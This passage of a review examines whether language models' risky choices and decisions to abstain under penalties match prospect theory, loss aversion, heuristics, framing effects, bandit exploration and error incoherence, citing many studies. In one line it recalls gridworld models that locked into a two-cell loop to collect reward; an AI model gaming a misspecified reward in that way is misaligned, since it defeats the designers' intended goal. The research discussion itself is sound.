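| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 0.07 | 0.26 | No |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.16 | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | 0.21 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues conclude that prospect theory fits larger models better but that their loss aversion is unstable. The fit doesn't improve steadily with size, since the theory fits the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model worse than the 7-billion one. Even some of the "reliable" values are hard to believe, such as a λ of 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B, which would mean that the model treats a $100 loss like a loss of about $1 or less.

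The method may have produced some of this spread. Wang and colleagues' formula has no equivalent of μ, so it can fit a model that chooses very consistently only if other parameters, including λ, widen the gap between the options' values. They also told GPT-5 mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values, which might have made those models' choices less regular. Replacing the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "very likely" also changed the estimates.

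*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, cites an earlier study that also found that loss aversion differed from model to model. The evidence doesn't support a single λ for all language models. In the best-fitting data, most recent models are close to neutral.

### Models that copy reported loss aversion

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether a model's loss aversion (λ) depends on what it has read about people. They described a made-up experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, in which participants could accept or refuse each of six coin tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version, most participants were loss-averse and refused to risk $5 to win $6. In the other, 65% accepted a toss that could win or lose $6. The researchers then offered the models the same tosses, in 100 independent sessions per condition.

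| Reported behaviour of people | GPT-4o λ | Qwen λ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |

A λ of 1.74 means Qwen typically refused to risk $4 to win $6, giving up an average gain of $1. The gain-seeking values are close to what a neutral model would get with this method, so the reports of gain seeking may have prevented loss aversion without causing gain seeking.

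In another experiment, the models read the abstract of a real meta-analysis before choosing. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion, 1.04 after Yechiam and Zeif's, and 1.09 with no paper. Qwen's values moved in the same direction, but only from 1.05 to 1.17. The full papers had a smaller effect on GPT-4o than the abstracts, with a λ of 1.52 after Brown and colleagues' paper and 1.08 after Yechiam and Zeif's.

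These results suggest that the models imitate people rather than having a built-in dislike of losses. If GPT-4o had a fixed λ, reading a report of people's choices wouldn't change it, since the report contains no information about the coin toss itself. Sample size also made almost no difference, though a careful reader would give less weight to a study of 43 people than to one of 10,583. The models copied the behaviour even when the paper described it as a bias.

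Instruction-following could explain part of the result in the experiment with the abstracts, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. The fictional experiment doesn't appear to have included that instruction, so it is better evidence. Both experiments show how models respond to text in the prompt. It is plausible that models get their usual level of loss aversion from training on similar text, but testing this would require comparing models trained with and without such text.

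GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B also date from 2024, before reasoning models became standard. Newer models might calculate the average winnings and ignore the report. Even GPT-4o copied much less when it answered all the gambles together. The reports then affected its choice only when the gain and loss were equal.

### Would loss aversion explain responses to penalties?

The claim that language models follow prospect theory can mean that the theory fits their choices, that each model has a stable λ, or that loss aversion explains how models respond to penalties. The theory fits the choices of several recent models well, but mostly for reasons unrelated to losses. It is doubtful that each model has a stable λ, since one abstract raised GPT-4o's λ from 1.09 to 1.79, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 1.07 to 1.28 when Marks and Vollberg put all the gambles in one prompt.

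None of these studies tests whether loss aversion explains responses to penalties, but a short calculation, original to this reference, gives a prediction. If the reference point is the 0 that abstaining earns, λ multiplies the penalty k in the answer threshold, and a loss-averse model should answer only when:

p − (1 − p) × λk > 0, so p > λk / (1 + λk)

| Penalty k | Threshold, λ = 1 | λ = 1.07 | λ = 1.96 | λ = 2.25 |
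|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

At a penalty of k = 1, a model with the classic human λ should decline every question that it has a 50–69% chance of getting right, even though answering would increase its expected reward. Adding probability weighting with γ = 0.7 raises the threshold for answering from 69% to 76%, because the model also overweights the smaller chance of being wrong.

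Loss-averse models should therefore abstain too much, but models told about a penalty often abstain too little. If a model answers a question at 70% confidence when the penalty is 10, its λ is at most 0.23 by this formula. Taken literally, that value would mean the model is almost indifferent to losses.

Overconfidence is one reason a loss-averse model might answer too often. A model that wrongly estimates a 99% chance of being right would answer at a penalty of 10 even with a λ of 2.25. Answering too often therefore doesn't rule out loss aversion unless the experiment also controls the model's confidence. But overconfidence can't explain all of the excess answers, because models often answer when their stated confidence is below the threshold.

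Moon's test with the probability stated in the prompt removes much of this uncertainty. The points at which the final OLMo 3 model switched from abstaining to answering imply a λ of 1.2 at a penalty of 1 and 0.24 at a penalty of 9. No single λ explains both switch points, but a model that mostly ignores the size of the penalty would behave roughly this way.

Habits from training are another explanation. Training without a penalty for errors favours guessing, and a model may keep guessing after a prompt introduces a penalty. Training can also change how a model handles gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an ideal chooser that maximises its average payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with the ideal chooser's at 0.86 to 1, while the leading conversational models' choices correlated with them at below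 0.5. No leading model's choices correlated with people's at above 0.42.

Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B with and without specialised maths training. The maths version was much closer to the ideal chooser. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups, which makes it a more plausible explanation than loss aversion for why models differ on gambles. But they didn't test decisions about whether to answer.

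For a trained penalty, λ is even less relevant, because the penalty acts through the advantage and not through a decision by the model. In the simple version of GRPO, an advantage of −0.5 counts as much as one of +0.5. The group's average works a little like a reference point, but results below it get no extra weight. Researchers can add such a weight, as Zhu and colleagues did by scaling down rewards, but they choose its size themselves.

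A trained model could still be more cautious than its penalty justifies. To check for this at k = 1, a designer could look at questions that the model would get right 50–69% of the time if it had to answer. A neutral model should attempt them, and one with a λ of 2.25 should decline them. Declining wouldn't prove loss aversion, though, because a model that underestimates its own accuracy would do the same.

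### Building prospect theory into training

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used prospect theory to design a training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. The method trains models on single responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need paired comparisons.

For each response, the method calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began. The reference point, z₀, is the average of this number over the model's responses, in other words the KL divergence. With the two weights written here as w_D and w_U, each example adds the following to the quantity that training tries to reduce, as *SLIME* (2026) sets out:

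Desirable: w_D × (1 − S(β(r − z₀)))

Undesirable: w_U × S(β(r − z₀))

S is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β controls how quickly it levels off. Training reduces the total by making desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. This effect is strongest near the reference point. It is about 14 times weaker when β(r − z₀) is 4 or −4, so training has little further effect on responses whose probabilities have already changed a lot.

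Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original value function with S because the original's exponent made training numerically unstable. S treats gains and losses symmetrically, so any loss aversion has to come from the ratio of w_U to w_D, which developers can set to suit their data. With 1,000 desirable examples and 10,000 undesirable ones, for instance, a w_D of 10 and a w_U of 1 would give the two groups equal total weight. Each undesirable example would then count a tenth as much as a desirable one, the opposite of human loss aversion.

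KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of responses, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO also has some features of prospect theory, such as a reference point. In an earlier comparison, methods with these features matched or beat two methods without them, although the difference was statistically significant only for models of 13 billion parameters or more. The researchers conclude that no single formula is best in every setting.

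KTO's value function is meant to describe the person judging the responses, and the developers write it into the training formula, so KTO's success doesn't show that language models experience losses as people do. KTO might work well because its updates fade for responses that have already moved far from the reference point, which would be useful whether or not the function describes human psychology. To find out whether KTO makes a model loss-averse, researchers could train copies with different ratios of w_U to w_D, offer each copy the same gambles, and see whether λ rises with the ratio.

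## Testing for heuristics and inconsistent choices

Models told about a penalty often abstain too rarely, and loss aversion doesn't explain this. Psychologists have other accounts of how people choose, including rules of thumb (*heuristics*) and inconsistency. Under some of these accounts, a larger penalty would change behaviour very little.

### Four rules and what they predict

A person who *satisfices* takes the first option that is good enough and stops looking. Someone who chooses *in proportion to past payoff* picks an option that has paid twice as much about twice as often, although always picking the better one would earn more. *Frequency copying* means repeating the most common past action, whatever it paid. In the fourth account, the person has a stable preference but makes random errors, mostly when the options are close in value. Researchers usually write this *noisy choice* rule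 as:

P(option) = e^(value/T) / (the sum of e^(value/T) over all the options)

T is the *temperature*. When it is close to 0, the best option nearly always wins, and when it is very large, all the options are about equally likely. (Developers set a similar temperature when a model generates text, but here researchers estimate T from the choices.)

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and can abstain for 0 points. Answering earns +0.4 on average at a penalty of 1, −0.8 at a penalty of 5 and −2.3 at a penalty of 10. The rules predict these chances of answering:

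| Rule | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise average reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Satisfice: answer unless the expected loss exceeds 1 point | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Choose in proportion to past payoff | 58% | 46% | 44% |
| Copy frequent actions, after 8 answers in 10 questions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Noisy choice, T = 1 | 60% | 31% | 9% |

(The payoff rule can't handle negative numbers, so that row uses the equivalent scoring in which a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. It also needs experience of the payoffs, so a penalty that appears for the first time in a prompt should have no effect.)

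At a penalty of 1, noisy choice and proportional choice are almost impossible to tell apart, but at 10 they differ by 35 percentage points. An experiment therefore needs to test several penalties. If the model's choices stay the same across penalties, the cause could be frequency copying, or the model may not use the number at all. To distinguish between these explanations, the experiment also needs to change the past actions in the prompt.

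### Repeated choice with feedback

Researchers study these rules with *bandit* tasks, named after slot machines. The player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown average payoffs and sees the result each time. Trying a new button can mean a lower payoff now, but it may reveal a better button for later choices.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave such tasks to Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, for 50 rounds each. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the larger two tried about 6.5. With twenty, even the largest models tried 45% of them. After the first ten rounds, the models tried few new buttons and kept choosing the best one they had found, which the researchers call *greediness*. This resembles satisficing, but a satisficer would stop at any button above a fixed standard, and the experiment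 didn't test whether the models used such a standard.

To test whether models copy the most frequent action, the researchers wrote histories of random choices in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time and the largest only 14%, compared with 10% expected by chance. The researchers attribute the copying to the models' early training on text, which rewards continuing a pattern.

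They also asked the largest model to use the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm, which adds a bonus to the average payoff of buttons that the player has rarely tried. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But in those cases the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). This *knowing–doing gap* resembles the gap between models' stated confidence and their decisions to answer.

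Reinforcement learning on the tasks' payoffs reduced these faults but didn't remove them. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Its share of copied choices fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained short repetitions, but stayed high when the repetitions were long. Adding a reward of 1 during training for trying each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The largest model, without this training, nearly matched UCB once it had seen the result of every button, so it could evidently use the information but didn't collect it on its own.

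Greediness sometimes works well, though. With twenty buttons and only 50 rounds, the larger models lost less reward than UCB, because trying every button takes up much of the game.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, partly replicated the early commitment with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. On each of 100 trips, the models chose between two planets, X and Y. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models stuck to one planet for at least 80% of trips in 90–97% of runs at the most predictable setting. This didn't reduce their expected rewards, because the planets were equally good. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, GPT-4.1 and Gemini averaged 73 and 74 rewards, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. But the models nearly always tried X first, so we can't tell whether they learned that X was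 better or just happened to start with it. Making Y the better planet in half of the runs would have helped separate these explanations.

The researchers explain the results with the noisy choice rule, plus a formula that moves each planet's value slightly towards the latest payout. They capped 1/T at 5, and nearly all the estimates reached the cap. Even at the cap, the rule seems to predict too much switching. If one planet has a learned value of 0.25 and the other 0, the rule gives a 78% chance of choosing the first, and so predicts a switch on about one trip in five. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. A tendency to repeat the last choice might fit better, and Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest adding one to the model.

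Sticking with an early choice hurts performance when that choice is bad. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

However, models do well on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose cards from four decks, some of which lose money in the long run. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all significantly outperformed people. They adjusted to results faster than people did and chose more predictably. Early commitment therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to learn from losses, although the models may have read about this famous task.

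The knowing–doing gap can persist even with longer reasoning. In a set of biochemical search problems, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts. How strongly they stated this intention did not correlate with how new or rare their next choice was, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground it covered.

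### The same choice in different words

People often choose differently when a description emphasises losses instead of gains, even if the outcomes are identical. This *framing effect* is separate from loss aversion. According to prospect theory, people avoid risk when the outcomes look like gains and take risks when the outcomes look like losses.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on invented stories. Each story offered a choice of a guaranteed 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all worth the same on average. The table shows how often the models chose the guaranteed option.

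| Story | Described as a gain | Described as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Prospect theory predicts a lower figure in the last column. That happened in three stories, but the career story showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A single human-like attitude to losses can't produce both results.

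Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same gambles in mathematical notation. The models called the options equal in 396 of 400 replies. When the prompt required a choice, they took the certain option in every valid reply, under both framings. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The mathematical prompt defined the value of a change as the change itself, which amounts to an instruction to ignore risk. The championship story changed the facts along with the wording. The game was tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, which gives a coach good reason to gamble.

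Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner comparison by wording the outcomes of each problem once as gains and once as losses. For example, one version described the safe option as certain to save 200 of 600 people, and the other described it as certain to leave 400 dead. Six models, answering without extended reasoning, chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often in the loss version. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash and largest for Llama 4 Maverick.

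The researchers also let the models read up to four cards with details about the options. GPT-4.1's gap then shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. But most of the details counted against the gamble, and the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time under gain wording, so any new argument for safety would narrow the gap even if the wording mattered as much as before.

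Models trained for reasoning may be less susceptible to framing. Ge and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were insensitive to it, while conversational models were more sensitive than people were. Payne found no such advantage for o3 or the reasoning version of Claude. The results probably differ because Ge and colleagues used gambles in which one option had a higher average payoff, so a model that calculated the averages would choose the same option under either wording. In Payne's stories the averages were equal, so the choice depended on the details of the story.

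Framing also affects choices that don't involve gambles. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) presented a group voting problem to 82 models in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose the second option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found that restating a probability as a loss or a gain changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases involving high-stakes advice. Most of those changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than reversals.

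A penalty can also be framed either as a loss for errors or as points for abstaining. In Moon's experiments, results differed more between two paraphrases of the points version than between either paraphrase and the penalty version. An evaluator who compares only one wording of each version could mistake an effect of the wording for a response to losses.

### Consistent errors and varying errors

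A model that makes the same mistake every time needs a different remedy from one that makes different mistakes when it repeats a task. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error *bias* and the varying part *variance*.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions many times, and each is wrong 20% of the time overall. Model A is always wrong on two questions and always right on the other eight. Model B is wrong on one attempt in five at every question. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, and a model is wrong on a fraction q of its attempts at a question, then for that question:

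Bias² = q²

Variance = q(1 − q)

Bias² and variance add up to q, the error rate. Model A's errors are entirely bias, because q is either 1 or 0. For Model B, bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, so variance makes up 80% of the error. Taking the majority of five attempts would cut Model B's error rate from 20% to about 6%, but wouldn't help Model A.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. (Their main results use a version of the formula for probabilities, but squared errors gave a similar picture.)

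Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions prompt longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. Errors were more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. When the researchers averaged several answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts.

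Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

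That conclusion depends on a ratio, variance divided by total error, which can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 0.09 in a smaller model to 0.01 in a larger one, and variance falls from 0.09 to 0.04, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but total error drops from 0.18 to 0.05, so the larger model is more reliable in absolute terms. The evidence on size from real models comes from a single family of up to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test why variance accumulates.

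A more serious limit for reward designers is that the tasks had correct answers that matched the training objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part caused by the model missing its training objective and a part caused by the objective being wrong. They expect the second part to dominate when designers specify the objective badly. For example, the gridworld models that locked in to a two-cell loop behaved consistently and earned the reward, so all of the error was in the reward.

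### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

A model can make variable errors and still have a stable preference, since the noisy choice rule includes both. A more direct test is to give a model choices between many pairs of outcomes and check for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that such cycles became rarer in larger models and fell below 1% in the largest. The researchers also gave each outcome a number, called its *utility*, and found that these numbers accounted for the choices more accurately as models grew. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirmed the basic result in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. Utilities fitted to some pairs predicted 94.4% of choices on other pairs.

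This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make varying mistakes on a hard science question. The model also may not act on its ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites another study that found only moderate coherence between stated preferences and actual choices. So a model that consistently says it prefers a high score won't necessarily work harder, or abstain more, to get one.

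### Predicting the response to a new penalty

A human model with several adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of choices after the fact. A stricter test is to fit it at some penalties and predict behaviour at others. For abstention, the test could work like this:

1. Choose questions with known answers and state the probability of being right in the prompt, as Moon did.
2. Record how often the model answers at penalties of 1, 5 and 10, with several attempts and wordings for each.
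3. Fit each human model to those results and predict the answer rate at penalties of 3 and 50.
4. Compare the prediction errors with those of simpler accounts.

One simple account is that the model maximises its average reward. Another is that it keeps doing what its earlier training rewarded, whatever the prompt says. On this second account, a model trained without a penalty for errors should keep answering at every stated penalty, and one trained with a penalty of 5 should keep declining questions it has a 70% chance of getting right. If a theory of human choice predicts the model's behaviour no better than this account, it adds nothing to the explanation.

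The published results allow a rough version of this comparison. Under Moon's basic prompt, abstention fell by about 5 points as the stated penalty rose from 1 to 9. An account in which the stated penalty has no effect predicts no change, so it is off by about 5 points. Noisy choice with fixed beliefs predicts a rise, so it is off by more. The training account also fits the maths experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, where the trained penalty changed abstention much more than the stated one did. But neither team designed its experiment to compare these explanations.

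In the closest existing test, Ge and colleagues fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory to choices between gambles and tested it on choices left out of the fitting. Its predictions for leading reasoning models correlated with their actual choices at 0.96 to 1.00, but assuming that these models maximise their average payoff, which requires no fitting, worked nearly as well. Prospect theory added more for conversational models, which the payoff rule describes poorly, and its predictions correlated with their choices at 0.55 to 0.87. When the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, these correlations fell to between 0.45 and 0.58.

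Ge and colleagues varied gambles rather than penalties for wrong answers. Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a learning rule to their bandit results but reported no predictions for new conditions. Schmied and colleagues described their AI models' habits but did not fit a model of human choice. None of these studies compared a model of human choice with a training-based explanation at new penalty levels.

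Accurate prediction wouldn't prove that a model decides as people do, either. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that context shifted models' choices predictably, but through a different mechanism than in humans. Changing a model's training is a better way to test what causes its choices. Ge and colleagues compared open models at successive stages of training and found no systematic effect from the later preference and reinforcement stages. They suggest that the difference between reasoning and conversational models may come mainly from the earlier stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. If so, an account based only on past rewards would also be incomplete, because part of a model's response to a penalty would come from the examples it copied. Researchers could separate the effects of examples and rewards by training copies of one model on the same examples with different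 penalties, then testing every copy at stated penalties that none had seen.
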